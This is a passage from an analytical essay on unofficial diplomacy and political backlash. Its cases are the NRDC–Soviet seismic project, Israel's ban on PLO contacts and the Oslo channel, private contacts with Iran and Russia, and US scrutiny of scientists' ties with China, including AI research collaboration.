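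The administration resisted the project mainly by restricting visas. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring one. They declined, and their leader, Igor Nersesov, explained at a press conference, "We are seismologists, not nuclear specialists" (Los Angeles Times, *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*). In November 1986 five of them came to California for about a week and helped choose the sites without seeing them. They applied again in February 1987 and met the same conditions. The two teams could not announce joint work in the Nevada desert until April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

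The dispute kept Soviet scientists out of the field for nearly two years, but it didn't stop the project, because Americans could run the Nevada stations themselves and share the data. After resuming testing in February 1987, the Soviet government arguably did as much damage by ordering the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. As a side effect, these orders gave the outside world its first official notice of Soviet tests.

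### What the instruments could prove

The argument over CORRTEX was partly an argument about which treaty to negotiate. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had never approved it, and from 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude of the seismic waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past tests. American experts had worked out the constants largely from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. In places where the waves travel better, the same explosion looks bigger. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that came out as 300 kilotons on the Nevada formula.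 They argue that the accusations against the Soviet Union resulted from using too small a correction. NRDC's early measurements confirmed that one important type of wave weakens less in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

Stations inside the Soviet Union could also combine several kinds of wave. If each kind gives the yield to within a factor of K, then Z independent kinds together give it to within a factor of

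F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With an uncertainty factor of 2, 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With three kinds of wave, the factor is about 1.5 and the range narrows to roughly 100 to 225 kilotons.

CORRTEX measured how fast the shock wave from a nuclear test crushed a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. It required the cooperation of the country doing the test, so it could help check a limit on declared tests but could never catch a secret one, which made it useless for policing a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon job, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw these limitations as "virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for a ban. Paine's account of the administration's motives needs some caution because he campaigned for a test ban, but Gaffney, who opposed one, described the same strategy.

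### From the House floor to the Joint Verification Experiment

NRDC officials readily admitted that they wanted to pressure Reagan into negotiating a test ban that he opposed. In August 1986 Paine put up a display about the monitoring project in a lobby that House members passed through on their way to vote. On 8 August the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding moratorium it had adopted. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped it days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

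NRDC thought the project had won over important moderates, though it had an interest in thinking so, and the Soviet moratorium may have persuaded some of them anyway. Still, the project was an unusually direct use of unofficial work in domestic politics. The administration could fairly complain that a private group had joined an arm of the Soviet state in a project meant to change US policy.

Official talks followed. In September 1987 the two governments announced negotiations that would begin with better verification of the existing treaties and end, in theory, with a complete ban on nuclear tests. The administration had previously refused to discuss such a ban while the United States relied on nuclear weapons. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the governments agreed at a summit that December to hold a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would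 measure an explosion at the other's test site. They carried it out in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty in September 1990 with no votes against.

It's much less clear that NRDC brought this about. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, a blog post by a specialist, credits the private project with prompting the official one. Physics Today suggested at the time only that it may have helped restart negotiations. But Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed anything. Congress had also already ordered a study of joint seismic monitoring, which Reagan sent that August with his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Study on Soviet-United States Nuclear Testing* (1986). In UNLV's *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004* (2004), Wade, an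 Energy Department official who helped negotiate the experiment, traced its origins to the companion treaty, signed in 1976.

Paine argues instead that the administration wanted "to take away the baton" from the private scientists. White House officials privately told Scientific American much the same in 1988. They hoped the appearance of progress would draw attention away from people who wanted a real ban. If that's right, the unofficial work helped start official talks by making officials uncomfortable, not by giving them a draft or political cover, and the resulting talks were narrower than the scientists wanted.

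The government took on some of the work through more ordinary channels. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress that the US Geological Survey continue the monitoring with 12 stations. But in April 1988 the Survey and a group of American universities started a joint seismic programme with the Soviet Academy. Cochran says the Air Force later took over funding for NRDC's own team.

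The project's most valuable result may have been a personal contact with Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who had sat silently through the Moscow meeting in May 1986. In October 1991 NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists invited him to a workshop in Washington, where he met Thomas Neff, an American physicist who wanted the United States to buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. The United States and Russia agreed to this in 1993, and over 20 years the deal turned 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel. Cochran thinks the workshop made the deal possible, though he wasn't present when Neff and Mikhailov talked.

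The same organisers did not repeat that success with nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In July 1989 NRDC and Velikhov tested ways of detecting a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The State Department had dismissed a similar Soviet proposal the year before, partly because it doubted that the detectors would work in realistic conditions. Arms Control Wonk attributes this to the United States' large lead in these missiles and its reluctance to limit them. Officials' interest in an agreement apparently mattered more than the quality of the private groundwork.

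### Israel's ban on meeting the PLO

Israel made private contact with its enemy a crime and prosecuted people for it, whereas American prosecutors had hardly ever enforced the Logan Act. The government designated the PLO a terrorist organisation in January 1986. That August the Knesset, Israel's parliament, outlawed contact with anyone holding a position in such an organisation if the contact took place "knowingly and without lawful authorization," whatever its purpose. Labor and Likud, the two main parties, passed the law together while governing in coalition.

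Israelis on the left had been meeting PLO officials in Europe for years without being charged, according to MERIP's *Israel Cracks Down on Jewish Peace Activists* (1987). In November 1986 a group of them met a PLO delegation in Romania to challenge the new law. Prosecutors indicted four of the participants.

The best-known defendant was Abie Nathan, a peace campaigner who ran the Voice of Peace radio station. He went on trial in May 1991 for meeting the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, in Tunis on 10 and 16 March 1990. According to Amnesty International (1991), they reportedly discussed direct talks between Israel and the PLO and the fate of missing Israeli soldiers. Nathan, who had already served one sentence under the law, went on hunger strike to get it changed. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, 34 days into the strike, that the Knesset had refused. In October a court sentenced him to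 18 months, according to CPJ's *Abie Nathan*.

Three weeks after Nathan entered prison, the Likud government attended the Madrid peace conference. It then negotiated with Palestinians who openly took their orders from the PLO in Tunis. Critics of the law pointed out this contradiction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel May Talk To PLO, But Not Just Now*. Prosecuting people for private contacts evidently did not prevent official talks. The PLO itself was still excluded, but that was government policy before Nathan's trial, so his prosecution is not to blame.

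A Labor-led government took office in the summer of 1992, and its justice minister called the ban on contact with the PLO a blot on the statute book. The Knesset repealed it on 19 January 1993. In return, the opposition had insisted that contact with Hamas, Islamic Jihad and Hezbollah stay illegal, according to JTA's *Repeal of Ban on PLO Contacts Touted as Gesture of Good Will*. Nathan, whom the report describes as one of only two Israelis ever jailed under the law, flew to Tunis at once and telephoned Israeli television with Arafat, who used the call to ask for direct talks.

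### The Oslo channel

On 20 January 1993, the day after Israel repealed its ban on contacts with the PLO, two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, started talks with the PLO official Ahmed Qurei in Sarpsborg, a town south of Oslo. Hirschfeld had already met Qurei in London in December, when the ban was still in force. The legal risk did not stop him, but it might have delayed or deterred someone more cautious.

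The repeal and the government's tolerance of the academics probably came so close together mainly because both followed from the 1992 election. *Knesset Repeals Prohibition Against Liaising with PLO (1993)*, published by the Economic Cooperation Foundation, which Hirschfeld helped to found, notes that the repeal coincided with the channel and adds that repeal allowed Israeli officials to deal directly with the PLO. But the old law applied only to unauthorised contact, so a government that wanted to send officials could presumably have authorised them without the repeal, which mattered more to private citizens.

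Oslo is still the clearest case of transfer in this group, because the text, knowledge and working relationships all passed from private hands to officials within a few months. The academics reported to Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister, and Israel could have disowned them if the talks had leaked. By March 1993 they and the Palestinians had a draft declaration of principles. Uri Savir, the foreign ministry's most senior civil servant, took over the Israeli side in May, and a government lawyer then reworked the draft. Israel and the PLO signed the final version in Washington on 13 September.

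Secrecy protected the channel from backlash until late August, when the two sides had already settled the terms. But it also left the Israeli public unprepared. The Knesset approved the agreement by only 61 votes to 50. Opponents called it a betrayal, and the protests grew fiercer as Palestinian militants carried out suicide bombings. In November 1995 an Israeli extremist who wanted to stop the peace process murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin was a former army chief, the kind of leader who should have found it easiest to make peace. Evidently a hawkish record gives limited protection when the concessions are large and the violence continues.

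Most of this anger was about territory and security, and the professors' role in starting the Oslo talks was a minor grievance. The private channel made the talks easier to start, but an agreement negotiated by diplomats from the first day would probably have met much the same opposition.

### Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

Retired American diplomats and other private experts met Iranian officials from the early 2000s, when the two governments barely spoke. The International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts and lobbies governments to resolve them, claims some credit for the 2015 nuclear deal. It says the deal contained a compromise it had recommended since 2003, in which Iran would keep a small, closely monitored uranium enrichment programme and regain access to the world economy. The similarity does not show that negotiators took the idea from the group, because others had proposed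 similar bargains and Iran had long insisted on keeping some enrichment.

The most prominent American attack of the period targeted the official talks with Iran. On 9 March 2015, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published an open letter to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen" if Congress had not approved it. Negotiators nevertheless announced the outline of a deal on 2 April and completed it on 14 July. Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018, as the senators had warned the next president could. In Putnam's terms, the senators had raised the fear of involuntary defection. This could have led Iran to demand more or to delay, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether it did.

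The private contacts came under attack eight years later, in September 2023, when the news site Semafor and the opposition broadcaster Iran International published stories based on leaked emails from Iran's foreign ministry. The stories concerned the Iran Experts Initiative, a group of analysts of Iranian origin at Western think tanks and universities. Semafor's *How Iran used its ties to a top global NGO* describes the initiative as an influence operation that the ministry, then under Mohammad Javad Zarif, ran from spring 2014 to promote its position on the nuclear issue. Iran International's *Inside Tehran's Soft War* emphasises the analysts' links to Robert Malley, the Biden administration's envoy for Iran.

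Participants gave a different account in The Nation's *Disinformation and Deception in Tehran and Washington*, describing a loose group of Farsi speakers who worked together to reach officials who were hard to get meetings with. They had breakfast meetings with officials and chatted among themselves about the negotiations. They also pointed out that they had published criticism of Iran's policies. Ali Vaez, the Crisis Group's Iran director, called the stories "hatchet journalism." The Crisis Group said that it had no part in the initiative and that reporters had misrepresented its work.

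One email from Vaez to Zarif is harder to explain away. Vaez wrote that he considered it his "national and patriotic duty" to help oppose the idea of breakout time in public. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb, and American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's. The email appears in International Crisis Group's *Questions from Semafor/Iran International on ICG's Relationship with Iran's Foreign Ministry* (2024). In it, the organisation replies that its reports reflect its own view, not that of any one employee, and that it didn't work to advance Iran's position. Readers of an analyst's reports would reasonably want to know about such an offer, even though the analyst might have been flattering a foreign minister to keep access.

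If the plan was to discredit breakout time, it failed, because US officials kept the measure as their main yardstick and defended the final deal by saying it lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year. The initiative also came too late to start the talks. American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman before the initiative began, and Iran had signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013.

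The International Crisis Group and its accusers agree that private analysts mattered to the Iran nuclear deal, but both have reasons to exaggerate how much. The group's profile *Ali Vaez* credits him with leading its efforts to help bridge the gaps before the deal. A think tank needs such claims to attract funding, and a hostile reporter needs them to present a breakfast meeting as a conspiracy.

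The consequences for individuals are hard to separate from other events. The government had suspended Malley's security clearance in April 2023, months before the stories appeared, over an alleged mishandling of classified information. Anonymous sources told Iran International that Vaez had earlier lost a government job because he couldn't get a clearance. If so, a vetting office had blocked one route into government without any public attack. Republican senators also asked the Pentagon to suspend the clearance of another participant, Ariane Tabatabai, who worked there, but the Pentagon defended her vetting and she kept her job. A charge of softness was an odd one to make against her, since she had left Malley's team because she wanted more sanctions on Iran, according to a column in Semafor's *War and Peace in Washington* that defended such contacts.

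American and Iranian officials began a new round of nuclear talks in April 2025, under Trump, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June. The controversy over the analysts had little to do with the talks or the bombing. Trump had a record of hostility to Iran, so he could open talks without worrying about who had met Zarif.

### Former US officials and Sergei Lavrov

On 6 July 2023 NBC News reported that former US officials had been secretly talking to prominent Russians about the war in Ukraine. Three of them had met Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov for several hours in New York that April: Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and two fellows there, Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham. According to NBC, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Former US officials held secret negotiations concerning Ukraine with Russians* (2023), they wanted to keep channels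 open and find out where there might be room for negotiation. Responsible Statecraft (2023), an outlet that favours diplomacy, pointed out that official contact was rare at the time.

Both governments disowned the talks. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the next day that private citizens had held the meeting and that the US government had not used it to pass messages, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Former Council on Foreign Relations Chief Defends Russia Meetings*. A US official quoted by Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, said the administration had not encouraged the discussions and repeated its promise to make no decisions about Ukraine without Ukraine's involvement. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman called the report of the talks fake.

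NBC's sources said that the administration had known about the talks and that participants had briefed the National Security Council after the Lavrov meeting. This is compatible with what Sullivan said, since a government can listen to private citizens after their talks without having sent them. An administration that wanted information while avoiding blame would behave this way. But the former officials provided no political cover, because nobody in office would admit to wanting their help.

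Haass and Kupchan had argued in Foreign Affairs, in the same month as the meeting, for pushing towards a ceasefire, so their interest in talks was already public. There was good reason to object to the meeting, because the topics included Russian-held land that Ukraine might never recover and no Ukrainian was there. Haass replied that such meetings are conversations, not negotiations, and that people speak more candidly when they don't represent a government.

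Nothing public suggests that the meeting produced any diplomatic result. American and Russian officials, including Lavrov, opened talks on the war in Riyadh in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office promising to end it. Trump's election explains the timing far better than the work of three think-tank scholars almost two years earlier. The leak may have discouraged some people from joining later meetings, but no participant seems to have said so.

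### Which contacts become famous

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember the seismic project and Oslo because agreements followed, which makes unofficial work look more productive than it usually is. The Iran Experts Initiative and the Lavrov meeting became known because someone leaked them, and leaks usually bring political attacks. Most unofficial meetings probably lead to no agreement and no scandal, and hardly anyone writes about them.

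The bias matters most for the claim that backlash deters contacts, because contacts that backlash prevented or quickly ended leave little trace. The people in these cases were also unusually willing to take risks. Velikhov signed without permission, Hirschfeld met Qurei while such meetings were illegal, and Nathan went to prison twice. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence of what someone more vulnerable, such as an untenured physicist, would do.

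Backlash closed some channels. Nathan could not return to Tunis while he was in prison, although he resumed his visits as soon as the law allowed. Iran's restrictions were harsher. In January 2010, after months of protests over a disputed election, its intelligence ministry forbade Iranians to have contact with about 60 foreign organisations, including American think tanks. Nobody appears to have counted the dialogues that ended as a result. Yet Iran and the United States were holding secret official talks within about three years, so the ban on private contacts did not prevent official ones for long.

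The table leaves out those closed or forgotten dialogues, and adding up its rows would therefore be a mistake.

| Contact | Who attacked it | What the attack changed | Did official talks follow? | Did officials use the unofficial work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC and the Soviet Academy, 1986 | Richard Perle and others in the Reagan administration | Kept Soviet scientists out of the field in Nevada until 1988 | Yes, from 1987 | Partly. Congress used it at once, and the monitoring later gained government support. Its role in the official experiment is disputed. |
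| Israelis and the PLO, 1986–1993 | Both main parties, then prosecutors; opponents of the deal after August 1993 | Two people jailed; the later backlash fell mainly on the government | Yes, in Oslo from May 1993 | Yes, including a draft text |
| Western analysts and Iran, before 2015 | Journalists and Republican senators in 2023 (the 2015 letter targeted official talks) | Damaged reputations; little visible effect on policy | Already under way when the Iran Experts Initiative began | Claimed by the Crisis Group, but unproven |
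| Former US officials and Lavrov, 2023 | Supporters of Ukraine; both governments disowned it | Officials distanced themselves in public | Yes, in 2025, after a change of president | They took a briefing; no sign of further use |

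## What scrutiny did to US researchers' ties with China

From 2018 the US government investigated hundreds of researchers over their links with China, and social scientists have since measured how those researchers and their colleagues reacted. Hardly any of this research is about policy dialogue, but it probably provides the best data for testing one part of the chilling claim, that political scrutiny reduces the number of people willing to deal with a rival. People who stayed away from a famous dialogue are hard to find. Scientists' reactions are easier to trace because they publish papers, name their co-authors and apply for grants.

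The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen, mostly over "research integrity" problems such as hiding a Chinese affiliation on a grant application. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Police arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began asking universities about scientists who might have concealed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and 90% of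 the cases involved China. Some lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. *Pandora's Box* reports that the agency's director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

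Of the 445 respondents who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% said it was because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% because they worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to want to avoid grants, and their greater fear of doing research explained the difference.

These percentages are probably too high. The survey was conducted on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and it did not use a random sample. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and that respondents may have overstated the harm. Two similar surveys gave similar results, but they could easily share this bias.

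Researchers also do less than they say they are considering. Publication records show that growing numbers of scientists were returning to China long before 2018. By that year, the number of junior scientists returning annually was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021, it was five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. The trend sped up, but most of the increase came before the China Initiative.

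Most top AI researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. This is good evidence against an exodus, but researchers who stayed may still have cut contact with colleagues in China.

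### Publications and grants after 2018

To estimate what the NIH investigations did, Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar group that was less exposed. Their exposed group was 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with other foreigners but not with anyone in China. The basic equation is

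Yᵢₜ = β(Tiesᵢ × Postₜ) + αᵢ + ξₜ + Xᵢξₜ + εᵢₜ

where Y is the output of scientist i in year t, Ties is 1 for scientists with Chinese co-authors, and Post is 1 from 2019 onwards. The term α removes permanent differences between scientists, and ξ removes anything that affected everyone in a given year. X covers each scientist's earlier output and whether they were Asian, and ε is random error. The effect of interest is β.

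In the unadjusted averages, citations to the comparison group's papers fell from 114.0 per scientist per year before 2019 to 47.9 afterwards, mainly because newer papers had had less time to collect them. The same proportional fall would have taken the group with Chinese ties from 383.8 to about 161. Its average fell to 147.4, about 9% below that level.

With the adjustments, the difference in citations was 10.5%. The number of papers listed in PubMed, a database of medical research, fell by only about 2%. Scientists with Chinese ties therefore published nearly as much as before, but their work had less influence, either because it was worse or because others had become reluctant to cite it. They also published less with Chinese co-authors and did not make up for it by working with people in other countries.

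The 214 known cases are equivalent to about 0.6% of the group with Chinese ties. Even if all of those scientists had stopped publishing, that could not explain a 10% fall in citations unless they were far more prominent than their colleagues. The decline was also about as large at universities with no publicly known investigation. Most of it therefore seems to have come from scientists who had not been accused of wrongdoing.

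Interviews with 12 scientists fit this explanation. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and some felt they had to choose between American funding and Chinese colleagues. A mistake in a disclosure might lead to an investigation, and university rules on collaboration kept changing.

The pandemic may have contributed to the decline, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the decline began in 2019, before Covid, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. But the trade war and the China Initiative were under way at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of an NIH letter to universities.

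Scientists outside medicine had a similar experience. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with people from other countries. After tensions rose, those with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The funding gap may have arisen because agencies turned these scientists down or because the scientists had stopped applying, as many in Xie's survey said they wanted to.

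Many researchers with Chinese ties changed subject. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched topics had no significant shortfall in federal funding, but switching gave no protection in sensitive fields such as electronics and nanotechnology, and it did not significantly help Asian or junior scientists. A policy dialogue could lose expertise this way even if all its members keep attending, because a physicist who has left semiconductor research will know less about the field each year.

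### Joint research in AI

Joint papers by American and Chinese AI researchers were becoming much more common until about 2019. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that their number roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year. The international share of machine-learning papers fell from 2020 to 2024, which the paper links to reduced collaboration between the two countries. Marina Zhang, a researcher in Sydney who analysed 1.4 million papers across the sciences, found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

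The timing fits political scrutiny, but also other explanations. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used nearly two million AI papers to compare the number the US and China wrote together with the number expected if partners depended only on how much each country collaborated overall. The actual number grew, but from the 2000s onwards it fell further behind the expected number. The gap had been widening for more than a decade before scrutiny began in 2018, so scrutiny can't have caused it.

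New technology may also have reduced the need for co-authors. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of the journal PLOS ONE, suggests that AI writing tools now do some of the language editing that English-speaking colleagues used to do. In its data, collaboration across languages peaked in 2019, the year after the China Initiative began. Many of the papers published in 2019 came from projects that started earlier, which weakens the peak as evidence against a political effect. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes the general point that co-authorship reflects policy only indirectly and after a delay.

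Collaboration between American and Chinese institutions has been rare but fairly steady at NeurIPS, the top AI conference. Will Knight, a reporter at Wired, found it in 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 (2.7%) and 134 of 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%), a difference that could easily be chance.

There is less information on travel, which matters more for dialogues because a talk is much closer to a policy meeting than a joint paper is. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities." A professor at an American public university said that colleagues tend to overreact to be safe, though these are only two people's accounts.

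A mistake in March 2026 showed how quickly US caution can lead Chinese institutions to pull back. NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to bar anyone from an institution on a broad US sanctions list, which included dozens of Chinese organisations. The organisers withdrew the rule four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had stopped funding people to attend, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. The association also kept its decision not to count papers from the 2026 conference when judging scientists' work.

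One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home. So although public opinion probably matters less in Beijing than in Washington, Chinese participants can also face domestic penalties for contact with Americans. In this case, the cause was a compliance error, and nobody had criticised a Chinese scientist for meeting an American one.

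### Prosecution and a hostile climate

If prosecutions caused the withdrawal, purely verbal attacks on dialogues might do little harm. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, made the most serious attempt to separate the effects of prosecutions from those of verbal attacks. They compared 45,177 US-based researchers with Chinese names with 228,139 others. After 2016, the researchers with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than comparable colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Students with Chinese names also became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States.

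Flynn and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived hostility. The changes began in 2016, during Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, two years before the China Initiative and new visa limits. Researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants or past addresses had little reason to expect an investigation, but they were affected as much as those with such ties. The effect also depended on local politics. Applications from Chinese nationals to science and engineering doctorates fell by about a third relative to others at a university in a Republican-leaning state, but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state. These application data come from only two universities.

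The argument from timing is less convincing for publications than for applications. Most papers published in 2016 reported research done before the campaign. Prosecutions of Chinese-American scientists also began before the China Initiative. In May 2015, for example, federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and prosecutors dropped the case that September. An effect that began in 2016 could therefore be partly a reaction to earlier arrests.

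Comparing these results with those of Jia and colleagues helps, because one study is mainly about ethnicity and the other about ties.

| Who was compared | Change relative to similar people | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Asian life scientists with and without Chinese co-authors (Jia and colleagues) | About 10% fewer citations | Scrutiny of ties to China |
| Researchers with Chinese names but no ties to China, and others (Flynn and colleagues) | About 8% fewer papers | Hostile climate |
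| Researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, and others (Flynn and colleagues) | About 5% fewer papers | Hostile climate |

Both ties with China and Chinese ancestry seem to matter. Scientists with no Chinese ancestry lost influence if they had worked with China, and scientists with Chinese names published less even if they had not. In Xie's survey, 67% gave government investigations as a reason for feeling unsafe, 65% gave anti-Asian hatred and violence, and only 38% gave officials' attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Such attacks thus seem to frighten people less than the prospect of being investigated or personally threatened.

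None of these studies isolates the effect of the criticism that dialogue participants face, in which a politician or commentator names someone and calls the meeting disloyal. Such criticism is more personal than a speech about China but less dangerous than an indictment, so its effect probably falls between theirs and may depend on whether the person expects an investigation.

### Theft and undisclosed ties

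The government had reason to worry about these contacts. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. Xu had engineers at Western companies invited to China to give university talks, and one who accepted worked for GE Aviation. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Flynn and colleagues criticize the effects on science but accept that many American measures were a response to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage.

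Investigators of US academics found concealed ties to China more often than espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor of the Science journals, argued that investigators had found little if any evidence of trade secrets passing to China early, and that the illegal activity they did find was not worth the cost. In October 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released more than 700 pages of investigators' records from the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Its *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) describes cases of hidden Chinese appointments and salaries, some of which continued across several years and grants.

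The committee was campaigning for a bill and chose which records to publish, so the records do not show how common concealment was. But some of these people repeatedly failed to report a second employer, which is more serious than a paperwork error. Concealment also matters for dialogues, because an official who hears from an American scientist that Beijing is serious about AI safety should want to know whether a Chinese university pays that scientist. Strict disclosure rules might even help participants, because a complete public record would leave critics less to expose.

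The disagreement is largely about how broad the restrictions should be. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, accepts the need for vigilance but argues for keeping contacts open where they give the United States insight into a rival's capabilities. An agency that considers only what might leak out can easily overlook that benefit.

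### Pressure from Congress

Congress has changed universities' behaviour mostly without passing laws. In September 2024 the House China committee published a report on joint institutes with Chinese universities. That month Georgia Tech announced it would end its partnership in Shenzhen, and the University of California, Berkeley was giving up its stake in another institute there. In October the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the University of Michigan about its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Prosecutors had just charged five of the institute's students with misleading investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site. Michigan ended the partnership in January 2025.

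A chairman's letter has no legal force, but a university that depends on federal money has good reason to take it seriously. Security concerns could have led to some of these closures anyway, because Georgia Tech's Chinese partner had been on a US trade blacklist since 2020.

The 1979 agreement that sets terms for scientific cooperation between US and Chinese government agencies also became narrower. In June 2023 ten House Republicans urged the State Department not to renew it, and after two short extensions it lapsed in August 2024. The governments renewed it for five years that December, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

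This seems to fit the second half of the chilling claim, that official cooperation survives but loses a contested subject. But the critics had wanted no agreement at all, and the State Department had its own concerns about security and access to Chinese data. No public document appears to show that officials removed AI because of the criticism. The same administration had already begun official talks with China on AI, so it evidently saw joint research and talks about risk as separate matters.

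In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. Individuals could have faced up to 20 years in prison. The ban might have covered a workshop on AI safety testing methods, but probably not a discussion of what a treaty should contain. The bill has not become law. Later that year, the House added Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have cut off funding for researchers with certain foreign ties, but negotiators dropped it from the final version.

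Moolenaar's next attempt was the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2026. It would bar federal research money from supporting work with Chinese organisations on government restricted lists. According to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the ban would cover joint papers, shared data, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students. A month later, lawmakers introduced further bills to cut federal funding to universities with links to the CCP, as Phayul's *US lawmakers introduce bills to cut federal funding to universities* (2026) reports. In mid-October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

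Federal agencies have acted ahead of the law. In July 2026 the NSF replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with restricted organisations and their employees, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). In August academics warned that a proposed government-wide rule could bring the two countries close to complete scientific separation, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). In October the Pentagon announced that its audits of major universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations, which Moolenaar praised in a House Select Committee on the CCP press release, *Moolenaar* (2026).

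### From joint papers to policy dialogue

Policy dialogues won't necessarily fall by the same proportion as joint research. A dialogue needs perhaps 15 people from each country. If 500 Americans were qualified and willing, and scrutiny put off 40% of them, the organisers would still have 300 to choose from. But suppose only ten of the 500 speak Chinese, work on advanced AI and know the main Chinese laboratories. If eight of those ten drop out, the organisers can still fill every place, but they lose most of the people who can tell whether a technical promise is credible.

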